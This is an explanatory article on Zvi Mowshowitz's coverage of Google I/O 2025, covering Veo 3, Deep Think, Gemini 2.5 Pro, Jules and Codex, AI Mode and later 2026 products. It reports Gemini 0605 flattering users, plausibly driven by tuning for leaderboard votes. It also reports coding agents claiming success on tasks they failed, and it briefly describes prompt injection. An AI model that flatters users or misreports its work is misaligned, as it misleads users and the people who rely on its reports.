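# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google I/O 2025: Veo 3, Gemini 2.5 and Google's safety reporting

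## The conference, the post and the subscription plans

Google I/O is the annual conference where Google shows developers and the public what it has built and plans to release. The 2025 edition took place on 20 and 21 May in Mountain View, California, and was almost entirely about artificial intelligence. Google introduced a video generator that makes its own soundtrack (Veo 3), a stronger reasoning mode for its main model (Deep Think), a coding agent (Jules) and a wider release of a conversational form of search (AI Mode). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code repository. Google also introduced a subscription at $249.99 a month. The next day it published a list titled *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025).

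Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, covers AI week by week in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He was one of the people who tried to make sense of the conference as it happened, and he gave it a separate post, "Google I/O Day".

### How the newsletter works

Every week Mowshowitz publishes a numbered roundup. *AI #117*, published on Thursday 22 May 2025, two days after Google's keynote, has thirty headings, from job losses and school cheating to regulation, alignment and jokes. Many of the headings recur each week, so regular readers know where to look for a new model, a lawsuit or a jailbreak. When a subject outgrows its heading, he moves it into a separate post. He did this with four subjects that week: Google, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the odd behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok on the subject of South Africa,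 and an American agreement to sell AI chips to the Gulf states. Under "Huh, Upgrades", his usual heading for product improvements, he noted that he had already covered Google and moved on to small changes at Anthropic and xAI.

Mowshowitz typically quotes a social media post or a newspaper passage, with the speaker's name in front, and adds a sentence or a few paragraphs of his own. One item in the same roundup concerns Olivia Moore's account of an engineering professor at Imperial College who gave four AI systems a problem set that graduate students had two months to solve. Teaching assistants graded the results blind alongside the students' work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 4th of 36, ChatGPT came 27th, and Claude and Meta AI failed. Mowshowitz agreed that this kind of coursework is dying, called that probably a good thing, and suspected that "ChatGPT" here did not mean o3, OpenAI's best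 reasoning model at the time.

Much of each post is quotation, so readers have to keep track of who is speaking. For example, the roundup covers AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms. A commentator who posts as Deedy called it "insane" and listed its results, including a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method had needed. Mowshowitz was more reserved. He wrote, "As a proof of concept, it seems very important to me", but added that the model did not yet do anything of importance itself.

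Mowshowitz constantly uses the phrase "mundane utility" for the everyday practical value of present AI systems. Each roundup opens with two sections on it, one for cases where language models offer it and one for cases where they don't. The word "mundane" separates this value from the larger questions of what more powerful systems might do to the world, which he takes up later. In his view, AlphaEvolve had little mundane utility but mattered a lot to those larger questions. Tools that help executives with their inboxes were the reverse, offering a modest benefit now. He thought they had just become good enough for power users with too many messages, but not quite good enough for ordinary people. Google was selling something similar at I/O. Axios' *Google is putting more AI in more places* (2025) reported that Gmail would start drafting replies for paying subscribers that summer, based on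 their own email history.

### The post in its week

The roundup of 22 May sums up the conference as "Google announced all the things". The same sentence also mentions the Gulf chip sales, the release of Codex and OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of a device company from Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. Mowshowitz thought the outcome of the chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could be anything from reasonable to "civilizational suicide", depending on security arrangements that nobody had yet published. Anthropic had a livestream scheduled for half past twelve the same day. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and has had Mowshowitz on as a returning guest, joked with Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind about what to call their episode, and the joke became its title, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025* (2025).

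Mowshowitz jokingly called "Google I/O Day" "the ultimate 'huh, upgrades' section". He was acknowledging how much Google had announced, since it filled a whole post with the kind of news that normally takes up a few lines, but he was also classing the announcements as product improvements. The Google work he described as probably a big deal in the long term was AlphaEvolve, which the company had announced a week before the conference.

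Mowshowitz also commented on a long article by Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett about how Apple's AI effort went wrong. He contrasted Apple's failures sharply with the products Google showed on I/O day, and thought Apple was running out of time. On coding agents, he presented Google as following OpenAI, which had brought out Codex, "and then Google offered their version called Jules". That order is right as far as publicity goes, but Axios noted that both OpenAI and Microsoft had announced coding agents within days of Google putting Jules into public beta.

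The day had many upgrades and few surprises, and Google's chief executive offered a reason. Companies used to save their best work for the stage, but Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, said that Google was now just as likely to release its most intelligent model "on a Tuesday in March". If Google releases its strongest model whenever it is ready, the conference is left to show how that model is being added to search, email, video and code, which is roughly what the audience saw.

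### How much people were using Google's AI

The keynote included three usage figures, as of 20 May 2025. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. The Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, had 400 million monthly users. Pichai said 7 million developers were building with Gemini.

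The token figure is the most striking, having risen nearly fiftyfold in a year, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The analyst Benedict Evans (2025) compared it to counting "hits" in the early days of the web, or to studying YouTube by its bandwidth. He allowed that it indicates something, but an agent uses far more tokens than a chat does, so the total can climb steeply without a matching rise in the number of users. Divided among the app's 400 million users, 480 trillion tokens a month would come to 1.2 million each, the equivalent of about ten novels and more than almost anyone would use by chatting. Most of the volume must have come from elsewhere, such as developers' software and Google's own products, where a model may run without the user having asked for one.

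Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity*, a report from the 2026 conference, gave 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month and 900 million users of the Gemini app. Tokens had grown almost sevenfold in a year, while the app's users had a little more than doubled. The number of users is the better guide to whether people found Google's products worth opening, and 400 million was already a very large number in May 2025.

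The week's roundup reported that Google One, the subscription through which Google sells storage and other extras, had reached 150 million subscribers, up 50% from February 2024. Mowshowitz added that it was unclear how much the Gemini part of the package had contributed.

### AI Pro and AI Ultra

Google sold its consumer AI in two paid tiers from 20 May 2025. AI Pro, the standard plan, cost about $20 a month. AI Ultra was new and initially available only in the United States. Google promised Ultra subscribers the "highest level of access" to its AI apps and services, according to a press report reproduced in *Google I/O 2025* (Tsai, 2025). New Ultra customers could start at half price, $124.99 (Pawlan, 2025, *Inside Google I/O & more (May 21, 2025)*).

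| | AI Pro | AI Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $19.99 | $249.99 (introductory price $124.99) |
| Available at launch | Standard paid access to Gemini; speech translation in Google Meet | Highest usage limits; Veo 3; the video editor Flow; speech translation in Google Meet; 30 terabytes of storage |
| Promised for later | Personalised Gmail replies (summer 2025) | Personalised Gmail replies (summer 2025); Deep Think (not yet launched) |

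At full price, Ultra cost almost $3,000 a year, twelve and a half times as much as Pro. On the first day, the extra $230 a month mainly bought video tools. Deep Think, the feature most likely to attract someone who wanted a more capable model for research or programming, had not launched, so anyone who subscribed for it in May was paying in advance. Veo 3 was the one clear exclusive, but The Decoder's *Google shows AI filmmaking tool, XR glasses and launches $250 Gemini subscription* (2025) reported that business customers could also use it through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models.

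Mowshowitz's preferences that week give some idea of the competition Google faced. Asked in effect which model to use, he answered "o3 for everything other than generating images", unless the user was running into request limits. Where o3 was the wrong choice, he recommended Claude or Gemini. That put Gemini ahead of Grok, which he had trouble believing anyone used, but still made it an alternative to o3, and $249.99 a month is a lot to charge for an alternative. The price made most sense for people who wanted to make video, where OpenAI's o3 offered nothing comparable.

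At its May 2026 conference, Google lowered the entry price of Ultra to $100 a month, according to PPC Land's *Nobody clapped* (2026), which took the figure from the hosts of a technology show. *Inside Google I/O 2026* (Paige, 2026) reports that this tier includes five times AI Pro's usage limits, 20 terabytes of storage and beta access to Spark, an agent that keeps working while the user's laptop is shut. The price of the old $250 plan fell to $200, according to an anonymous summary, *Google I/O · May 19, 2026* (2026). AI Pro still costs $20.

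The cheaper plans came with tighter and less visible limits. Eigenwise's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) recounts that Google replaced its daily prompt limit with rolling five-hour and weekly caps on computing power two days before the 2026 keynote, and emailed AI Pro subscribers an explanation three days after the change. A long prompt to a strong model now uses up the allowance faster than a short one to a weak model. One Reddit user estimated that a Pro subscriber gets about $1.50 of computing per five-hour window, but Google's dashboard does not show the amount. Google also announced that Gemini CLI, its open-source command-line tool for programmers, would stop working with the subscriptions on 18 June 2026, and offered a closed-source replacement (Willison, 2026).

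### Finding the products, and knowing whether they were finished

Customers who bought a plan in May 2025 still had to work out where to find each feature. In Search, AI Mode was starting to roll out to everyone in the United States, but people who wanted it immediately had to opt in through Labs, Google's page for experiments. A more thorough version called Deep Search was coming only to Labs. Developers used AI Studio and Vertex AI. In *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill*, a Platformer journalist at the event remarked on the overlapping products and confusing names. Google seems to have accepted part of that complaint. Its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) includes the merger of AI Mode with AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, into a single search experience.

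Google's labels for how finished a model is are also confusing. A model in "preview" is open to users, but Google may change it before the final version. "General availability" means the finished release, which a business can build on with some confidence that it won't change. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model at the centre of the conference, and the smaller, faster Gemini 2.5 Flash were both in preview. In *Building with AI*, Google promised general availability for Flash in early June, with Pro "soon to follow".

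The distinction hardly matters to somebody drafting an email, because a preview model answers questions just as a finished one does. It matters more for safety documents. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its limits and its safety test results. If the developer waits until general availability to publish the card, millions of people may already have used the model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can read those results.

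## Veo 3 and Flow: generated video with sound

Veo 3 turns a written description, with or without an image, into a short video with speech, sound effects or music. Google calls this native audio because the model generates the sound together with the video instead of adding it afterwards. The previous version, Veo 2, made silent clips. Google's *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* introduced Veo 3 under the heading "Video, meet audio". PetaPixel's *Google's Veo 3 and Imagen 4 Generative AI Models Crank the Realism* (2025) reported that Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app or in the video editor Flow.

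### From a prompt to a clip

*Veo*, Google's technical report on the system, describes a method called latent diffusion. Raw video is too bulky for a model to handle directly. Eight seconds at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels comes to about 177 million pixels, each with three colour values. Veo 3 therefore works on compressed codes called latents. These are produced by autoencoders, one for video and one for sound. Each autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. The video latents cover both space and time, while the audio latents cover only time.

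Google adds random noise to the codes of real clips and trains a large neural network to remove it. Gemini models caption the training material at several levels of detail, so the network also learns which words go with which sights and sounds.

Generation starts from pure noise. The network removes some of it, guided by the prompt, and repeats the step until it has a clean code for the picture and another for the sound. The autoencoders then turn these codes into frames and a soundtrack. Because the network cleans up both codes together, a character's lip movements and voice take shape at the same time. A system that adds sound to a finished video has to fit the voice to lip movements it can't change.

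Users ask for sound in the prompt. In one example from Google's help pages, a captain turns towards the ocean and says "we set sail at daybreak!" On the same page, Google calls the feature experimental and promises speech only "in some cases". Clips lasted eight seconds at most. According to Google's *Flow Help Centre*, users could upscale them to 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels), which implies that the model's own output had a lower resolution.

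### What Flow added

Eight seconds is enough for a shot or two, so users had to join several clips to tell a story. The same character might look different in each clip because the model starts from new noise every time. Flow was meant to help with this. *Meet Flow* (Hume, Carey and Iljic, 2025) presented it as a tool built with and for creatives. *The Morning After* (Smith, 2025) described how users could continue an existing shot and choose the camera's movement and perspective. A feature called Ingredients let them supply a character or an object once and reuse it in later clips. Flow also kept a user's clips and prompts in one place, and a showcase called Flow TV displayed other people's videos with their prompts.

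At launch, however, Veo 3 did not work with shot extension, camera controls or Ingredients. When a user chose one of these features, Flow switched to Veo 2, according to Google's help pages. Subscribers therefore could not combine them with Veo 3's sound in the same clip. According to Engadget's *Google's new filmmaking tool Flow adds editing tools and some consistency*, Veo 2 seemed to be the core of the product, and the results would "still usually look creepy".

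### Google's comparison with rival models

Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), published three days after the launch, reports a test in which people compared Veo 3's clips with those of other models. Most of the prompts came from MovieGenBench, a collection Meta released with its own video model.

| Test | Prompts | Rival systems |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1,003 | Meta's MovieGen, Kling 2.0, MiniMax, OpenAI's Sora, Runway Gen-3, WAN 2.1 |
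| Video with sound | 527 | MovieGen, WAN 2.1, Kling 2.0 alone and with a separate sound model, MMAudio |
| Video from a picture and text | 355 | Runway Gen-4, Kling 2.0 Pro, WAN 2.1, MiniMax |

Veo 3 came first on overall preference and on how accurately it followed the prompt. The card does not give the win rates, the number of raters or the wording of the questions, so a reader can't tell a narrow lead from a large one. A competitor wrote most of the prompts, which counts in Google's favour. But Google ran the test itself, and few rivals could make sound at all, so first place in the second row was easier to win than it looks.

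Comparisons of this kind also rank models without measuring how good any of them is. A rater can prefer a clip in which a hand melts into a cup if the other clip is worse. Filmmakers need to know how many attempts it takes to get a usable shot, which a preference test doesn't measure. Google did acknowledge some weaknesses elsewhere, writing in the card that consistency through complex scenes and complex motion "remains a challenge". PetaPixel had listed text among the model's strengths, but Google's technical report describes Veo 3 as "still poor at generating text".

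### What Mowshowitz thought of it

Before the end of May, Mowshowitz gave Veo 3 its own post, *Fun With Veo 3 and Media Generation*. In *AI #118* (Zvi, 2025), he called it a "bonus fun post" alongside his two reviews of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The post describes *Prompt Theory*, a video whose characters discuss whether they are the product of prompts, as the first "legitimately good" AI-generated video he had seen. Before Veo 3, he had considered AI video only a curiosity.

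Mowshowitz credited much of the good videos' success to their writing. They told their stories through a series of very short clips, and he thought a great script in a style that suited the technology would be the key to using it well. He expected something "like the new TikTok, except with a higher barrier to entry". His evidence was a handful of videos that stood out from many others, so it shows what a talented person could do with Veo 3, not what a subscriber would usually get. Other early viewers noticed failures. 404 Media's *Why Does Google's New Veo 3 AI Video Generator Love This Dad* found the model "obsessed" with a single joke. Platformer saw a generated video at the conference in which an owl landed on a badger for a conversation that made no sense.

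Mowshowitz called sound a game changer. He thought the technology was essentially there for clips of up to eight seconds, apart from finer control and better editing tools. He hadn't yet seen anyone extend a clip to sixteen seconds, but he thought this was only a few months away, and that "the sky's the limit" after that. Flow offered most of these capabilities with Veo 2 but not yet with Veo 3, so they were sensible things to ask for.

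Price was the other obstacle. Mowshowitz put the cost at $21 for a minute of silent video and $45 with sound, so an eight-second clip with sound costs $6, even if it turns out badly. He agreed with a commentator who posts as Near Cyan that this was too much for personal fun, but he dismissed complaints from developers that 17 cents for an image from OpenAI was "insanely expensive", given what it costs to commission an artist. He also suggested that $10,000 might pay for a good two-hour movie if the maker could use half the footage. The sum is about right, since 240 minutes at $45 comes to $10,800, but using half the footage is optimistic for a story with recurring characters.

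Near Cyan expected most of the volume to come from people mass-producing YouTube Shorts for advertising money, and pointed out that Google would own both the model and the platform where people watched the results. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this too. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, predicted that cheap production would separate art made for the mass market from art made for its own sake, and improve both. Mowshowitz thought this could turn out well but was "highly unsure". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that bad material crowds out good, as machine-written prose arguably already had. Mowshowitz accepted the point but still thought people were better off with AI video and text, at least for now. He wanted better selection. Netflix viewers can search for anything, he wrote, but its recommendations probably determine most of what they watch, and platforms tend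 to build such systems to serve themselves.

Reactions elsewhere ranged from excitement to disgust. BGR's *17 Insane Veo 3 AI Videos That'll Stop You From Trusting Anything* (2025) expressed both excitement and alarm in its headline. Gizmodo's *Google Can't Turn You Into a Filmmaker* (2025) argued that the tools mainly made it easier to do a half-hearted job. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that image and video generation has a few minor good uses and many serious bad ones, and that Anthropic was wise not to sell it. Still, people had made tens of millions of videos with Veo 3 by July, according to Fortin, Martins and Odoom's *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (2025).

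### Deepfakes and watermarks

Before the release, Google had a team separate from the developers test Veo 3 for dangerous uses, such as making hacking tutorials or viral videos to raise money. The team found little evidence of risk. According to Google's technical report, small errors and garbled text made the videos "clearly fake", and the model's tendency to use dramatic angles and frequent cuts made it hard to produce realistic footage for coercing someone. The exception was deepfakes, fabricated footage of real people. Given a photograph, Veo 3 made "quite good" ones, though they were worse than those from dedicated tools and harder to control, especially in what the person said.

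This reassurance will not last long. Google was working to remove the garbled text and visible errors, and each improvement to the product reduces the protection they provide.

In early June Mowshowitz responded to complaints that people could use such tools to fake riots or election fraud, and that viewers might then doubt genuine footage too. He agreed that this was an obvious failure but didn't know what the critics had expected. He pointed out that anyone can stage and film a fake riot, and that it's hard to define an image that "can look like" one without banning a lot of harmless video. He is right about the definition, but the comparison with filming is weaker because staging a riot takes a street and a crowd. Generating one took a sentence and about $6, and its maker could produce fifty versions in an afternoon.

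Google's main answer was SynthID, an invisible watermark that it embeds in everything Flow generates. At I/O, it introduced a tool that checks for the watermark. Flow also put a visible label on videos by AI Pro subscribers but not on those by Ultra subscribers, according to Google's help pages. The people with the fullest access to the model could therefore make clips that ordinary viewers would not recognise as generated.

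Finding the mark is good evidence that a Google tool produced at least part of the video. It is not evidence that the video is deceptive, since an advertisement or a joke would have the same mark. If the detector finds nothing, the viewer learns very little, because the footage may be real, it may come from another company's model, or editing may have damaged the mark.

The coverage has improved since then. People can now check a video in the Gemini app, Chrome and Search. Google (2026) announced that OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID, as Nvidia had done the year before. Google also acknowledged that the scheme only works at scale if more companies join. Even then there will be gaps, because WAN 2.1, one of the rivals in Google's comparison, is an open model that people can run on their own machines without a watermark.

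### From Veo 3 to Gemini Omni

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, which tests Veo 3 on "zero-shot" tasks, meaning ones it wasn't trained to do. The researchers gave the model a picture and an instruction, such as to outline the objects or find a way through a maze, and looked for the answer in the frames it generated. Willison found the paper "very convincing" in arguing that video models could replace many specialised machine vision systems with a single general one, as language models have done for text.

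Mowshowitz's May post judges Veo 3 only as a medium for entertainment, which the paper suggests was too narrow. To generate believable video, a model has to learn something about how objects hold together and move, and that knowledge may turn out to matter more than the clips. That didn't make Veo 3 a practical tool for tasks like solving a maze, which a simple program can do instantly and with far less computation.

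Google announced Gemini Omni on 19 May 2026 at its I/O conference, which Pichai (2026) presented in *I/O 2026* as the start of an "agentic Gemini era". Omni accepts text, images, video and audio together as references for a new video, although at first the only audio it accepted was voices. Users edit by conversation. They can generate a scene and then ask the model to change the camera angle or lighting, or to fix lips that are out of sync with the speech, as Eigenwise describes. The first version, Omni Flash, went to subscribers on all of Google's paid AI plans and began rolling out for free in YouTube Shorts.

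With Omni, Google chose to work on control and editing, which supports Mowshowitz's view that these were missing. His remarks about cost and the "higher barrier to entry" apply less now that anyone with a phone can make a clip for Shorts for free. Near Cyan's point about distribution and Mowshowitz's worry about recommendations both look stronger, because YouTube now supplies the generator as well as choosing what people see.

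Mowshowitz's optimism about longer videos was only partly justified. jerrodlew (2026), a video creator whom Google invited to the 2026 conference, thought Flow was turning from a clip generator into a studio, but listed consistency, complex motion and accurate text as unsolved. Google had admitted the same three weaknesses in Veo 3 a year earlier, and they matter more in a long film than in an eight-second clip.

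## Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and the products built on Gemini

Apart from the video tools, most of what Google showed at I/O 2025 ran on its Gemini 2.5 models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. It accepts up to about a million tokens of text, images, sound and video at a time.

### How Deep Think works

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. A reasoning model normally follows one line, so if it makes a false assumption early in a proof, many later steps may depend on it. Pichai credited "parallel thinking techniques", and Google's launch announcement (2025) described a model that considers multiple hypotheses before it responds. Neither explained how Deep Think compares those lines of reasoning or turns them into one answer.

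Other researchers had already tried several ways of doing this. A system can run the same problem many times and take the most common answer, or have a model read all the attempts and either choose the best one or combine the correct parts of several. Voting works well for problems that have a numerical answer but is little use for proofs, because two correct proofs may share almost no lines. Proofs therefore need something to judge them.

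Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The real gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes and the system still has to recognise the right answer. Token use rises much more predictably. Eight attempts of 20,000 tokens each use 160,000 tokens, plus whatever the comparison takes. The user may not wait eight times as long, since the attempts can run in parallel on different chips, but Google has to pay for all of them. That helps to explain why it reserved Deep Think for its most expensive plan.

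Google announced results on three tests at I/O:

| Test | What it measures | Deep Think's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 USAMO | Proofs for the six problems of that year's United States mathematical olympiad | "Impressive", in Google's words |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems of the kind set in competitions | First place |
| MMMU | University-level questions that combine text with pictures, charts or diagrams | 84.0% |

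The USAMO was the hardest of the three for a language model, because a correct final answer earns few points without a valid argument. Its problems were also only two months old, so the model was less likely to have seen solutions in training. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent problems for the same reason. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, so some of the 84.0% may come from lucky guesses.

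At first, only trusted testers could use Deep Think. Axios reported that Google wanted to do more safety testing before a wider release. Ultra subscribers got Deep Think in August 2025, more than two months after the plan went on sale.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

By then, a more advanced version had taken the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for secondary-school students. Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 21 July that the model had solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points out of 42. The competition's coordinators marked the solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. The score was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, but it had evaluated its model itself and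 had not entered the competition.

Mowshowitz noted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that traders on prediction markets had considered a gold medal unlikely that year, but he was more interested in how the companies had done it. Google's 2024 entry had relied on specialist formal languages, in which a computer can check each step, whereas both 2025 winners were general-purpose language models working without tools. Mowshowitz took this as a sign of large, unexpected gains in other kinds of reasoning too. He wrote that the details made him "more freaked out" the longer he thought about them, but added that nobody knew how far the methods would generalise.

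*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The exam therefore had little chance of revealing new abilities. This is a good reason not to treat the medal as proof of a sudden leap in mathematical ability. But Mowshowitz's point about method still stands, because a general model that reaches this level without special machinery is more likely to be useful elsewhere.

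The medal is also a poor guide to what subscribers received, since they got a different version. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, covers the subscribers' version. The evaluators found it better than earlier models at using background knowledge and doing precise calculations, and thought it could be a helpful research assistant. But it showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations, which are serious weaknesses in that role.

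### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the leaderboards

In May, Mowshowitz had treated Gemini as an alternative to OpenAI's o3. He reviewed it at more length in June, after Google replaced the 6 May version (0506) with a 5 June version (0605). On benchmarks alone, he considered 0605 a solid upgrade and excellent for its price. He liked the model's personality much less, and thought the way Google pursued high scores had contributed to the problem.

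The leaderboard that worried him was LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. At I/O, Pichai said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led in every LMArena category and that Google's scores had risen by more than 300 points since the first Gemini Pro. A model with a 300-point lead would win about 85% of the votes. The June version gained another 24 points, which means it would win only about 53.5% of votes against its predecessor.

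Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they will prefer. If two answers are equally accurate but one begins by praising the question, a few voters may choose it for the compliment, and training on the results then makes compliments more common. Three or four extra votes in every hundred would raise a model's score by about 24 points, as much as it improved from May to June. Flattery may not have caused that improvement, but the leaderboard alone isn't enough to rule it out, because the votes don't record why an answer won.

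Mowshowitz was confident that Google was neither cheating nor lying about its results. But he thought it was optimising for benchmarks, and for things that resemble them, in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model already trained on a huge body of text. He was uneasy that Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 included a chart of LMArena scores, because some of what wins votes there made the model worse for his use. He attributed Gemini's personality to the fact that "the evaluators have no taste". If a company asks such people to judge personality, he argued, it will get a sycophantic, uncreative model.

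Other tests gave him some support. On LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions instead of asking for votes, 0506 had ranked fourth, but 0605 fell below Claude Sonnet 4 and two cheaper settings of OpenAI's models. Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks, found that 0605 made things up more often than 0506, though still less often than its main competitors. A model trained too hard for popularity might well show rising votes and falling accuracy. But Mazur also found strong results in social reasoning and creative writing, and Tim Duffy's comparison suggested that 0605 had recovered abilities that 0506 had lost in exchange for better coding.

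Users disagreed too, although even some of those who liked the model noticed the flattery. Gwern, who had hoped Google would not repeat its May changes, got "That's a fantastic observation!" in reply to his first question. Another user, Coagulopath, got three replies in a conversation, and each opened with a compliment. Stephen Bank reported "a huge uptick in my purported astuteness". But Samuel Albanie, who works at Google DeepMind, found 0605 more capable and less prone to error. Medo42 said it was the first model to get everything right on a personal coding test, and rated it both more sycophantic and better at fiction. Srivatsan Sampath called the coding awesome and had partly reduced the praise with written instructions.

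Those instructions are a reasonable fix for someone who has noticed the problem, but they help less when someone hasn't, such as a person who asks about a business plan and is pleased to hear that it's good.

Mowshowitz's own experience matched the complaints. When he tried Gemini alongside other models, it reminded him of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had become notorious for sycophancy that spring. He also hated its reluctance to express opinions, although he was most tempted to use Gemini when he wanted just the facts. He objected to how quickly Google replaced its models. Google ended support for 0506 on 19 June, two weeks after its successor appeared, and he pointed out that even a better model can break assumptions developers have built into their software.

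Google's newest models belong to the Gemini 4 family. Willison compared three of them, Carbon, Argon and Hydrogen, by having each draw pelicans at three effort levels. Choosing a model's effort level was Deep Think's selling point in 2025 and is now an ordinary setting.

### Jules and its rival Codex

A programmer gives Jules a repository, which holds a project's code and change history, and describes a job in ordinary language. Jules copies the repository into a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in the cloud, and works there while the programmer does something else. It can write tests, build features and fix bugs, according to *Google's new AI offerings include Veo 3 video generator, lightweight Gemma 3n*. The programmer then reviews the changes and decides whether to use them, so a bad edit wastes time but does not damage the working software.

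Mowshowitz said little about Jules. Shortly before its release, in *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, he predicted that Google would "once again Fail Marketing Forever", but that Jules could well be a better tool than OpenAI's Codex and would almost certainly be cheaper. The rest of the post is about Codex, which works similarly and has some of the same difficulties.

Mowshowitz thought people underestimated the value of running many coding tasks at once. Flavio Adamo, a user he quoted, had Codex move an old project to current versions of Python and the web framework Django. The work took 12 minutes instead of the usual weeks and left only a few problems to fix. Mowshowitz's main objection was that Codex still needed too much supervision for a tool designed to work in the background. In his weekly roundup, he agreed with Diamond Bishop, who disliked having to hand over a whole job and leave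 the code editor. That arrangement makes sense only if the agent usually succeeds, which he called "a terrible assumption".

Codex also had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI had cut it off to prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack the agent. Mowshowitz accepted that this worked for now, but it made software hard to test, and nearly everything he wanted to build involved "persnickety websites".

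He was most concerned about agents that report success when they have failed. A model can learn to do this if its training sometimes rewards a convincing claim of success as much as real success. OpenAI penalised reports that didn't match what Codex had done and rewarded it for admitting its limits. Codex then correctly reported 85% of impossible tasks as impossible, up from 15%. Mowshowitz called this a big help but wanted something closer to 99%. At 85%, an agent given twenty impossible tasks would fail to report three of them as impossible, so the programmer would still have to check every task it reported as finished. He thought developers should find every point in training where a model could get away with pretending.

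Jules's price matters less than its effect on a programmer's productivity. Mowshowitz argued that even $200 a month is "chump change" for a programmer if a tool makes them substantially more productive. By that reasoning, a cheaper agent isn't worth the savings if its work takes an extra hour to check each week.

By 2026, Google was promoting a newer coding product called Antigravity. Willison noted that its command-line version replaced Gemini CLI. Google was also building Antigravity into Search so that subscribers could describe a small tool, such as a wedding planner or a tracker for a house move, and have Search build it.

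### AI Mode

AI Mode brings a similar approach to search. The user types a question, gets a written answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions. The system splits the question into smaller ones, searches for them at the same time and has Gemini write a single answer from the results, a technique that Google's *The latest AI news we announced in May* calls "query fan-out". Asking whether a heat pump would pay for itself in an old house in Ohio might set off separate searches on equipment prices, winter temperatures, tax credits and electricity rates. Deep Search, which Google promised for that summer, extends the method to hundreds of searches for one question.

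This saves the user from thinking of the right searches, but it hides some of the work. If one search finds an out-of-date tax credit, the mistake may end up in an otherwise sound paragraph, and the user has to open the links to catch it.

Pichai said early testers asked questions two to three times as long as ordinary searches, which suggests that they trusted AI Mode with more complicated requests. He also defended AI Overviews, which then had 1.5 billion users. In the United States and India, AI Overviews had increased the number of searches of the kind that trigger them by more than 10%. Pichai presented this as a sign of satisfaction, but it could also mean that people searched again because the first answer hadn't settled their question.

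Mowshowitz added nothing about AI Mode in his roundup that week. By May 2026, AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users, according to Google, and people in nearly 200 countries could let it use their Gmail and photos without a subscription.

### Project Astra and Gemini Live

Project Astra is Google's research project on an assistant that can understand its surroundings, and Gemini Live is the product that uses the results. A person talks to Gemini Live while pointing a phone's camera at something or sharing the phone's screen. The model processes the speech and video together and replies aloud. The user can keep asking questions as the view changes, which is more convenient than sending a series of photographs.

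Android users already had these features, and Google began releasing them free on iPhones on 20 May 2025. Pichai said people were using them to prepare for interviews and train for marathons. Google planned to bring the same live conversation to Search that summer as Search Live. Mowshowitz does not list Astra or AI Mode among the upgrades in his roundup.

A year later, Google was focusing more on assistants that act on what they see and hear. Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026) reported better voice control in Gmail, Docs and Keep, along with a preview of Android Halo, which shows people what an agent is doing on their phone.

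### Agents that use the web

Google had already shown early versions of such agents in 2025. Project Mariner, a research prototype, could operate websites and learn a task from a single demonstration. Agent Mode, which Google promised to Gemini subscribers, was meant to handle errands such as apartment hunting. It would find Zillow listings that matched the user's criteria, adjust the filters and book a viewing.

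Mowshowitz had access to a similar product, OpenAI's Operator, but didn't bother with it. On tasks where it might have been useful, it needed so much supervision that he might as well have done the work himself. The few times he gave it a really annoying task, it "fell down and died". He decided to wait until other people reported great results.

Google's main agent in 2026 was Spark, which works while the user's laptop is shut. Google said its system runs each task in a fresh, isolated virtual machine and keeps the user's passwords away from the agent. Willison hoped these protections were "bullet-proof", because many people were about to trust Spark with very sensitive data. If they weren't, he thought Spark could be a leading candidate for the first major disaster in agent security.

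### Gemini Diffusion

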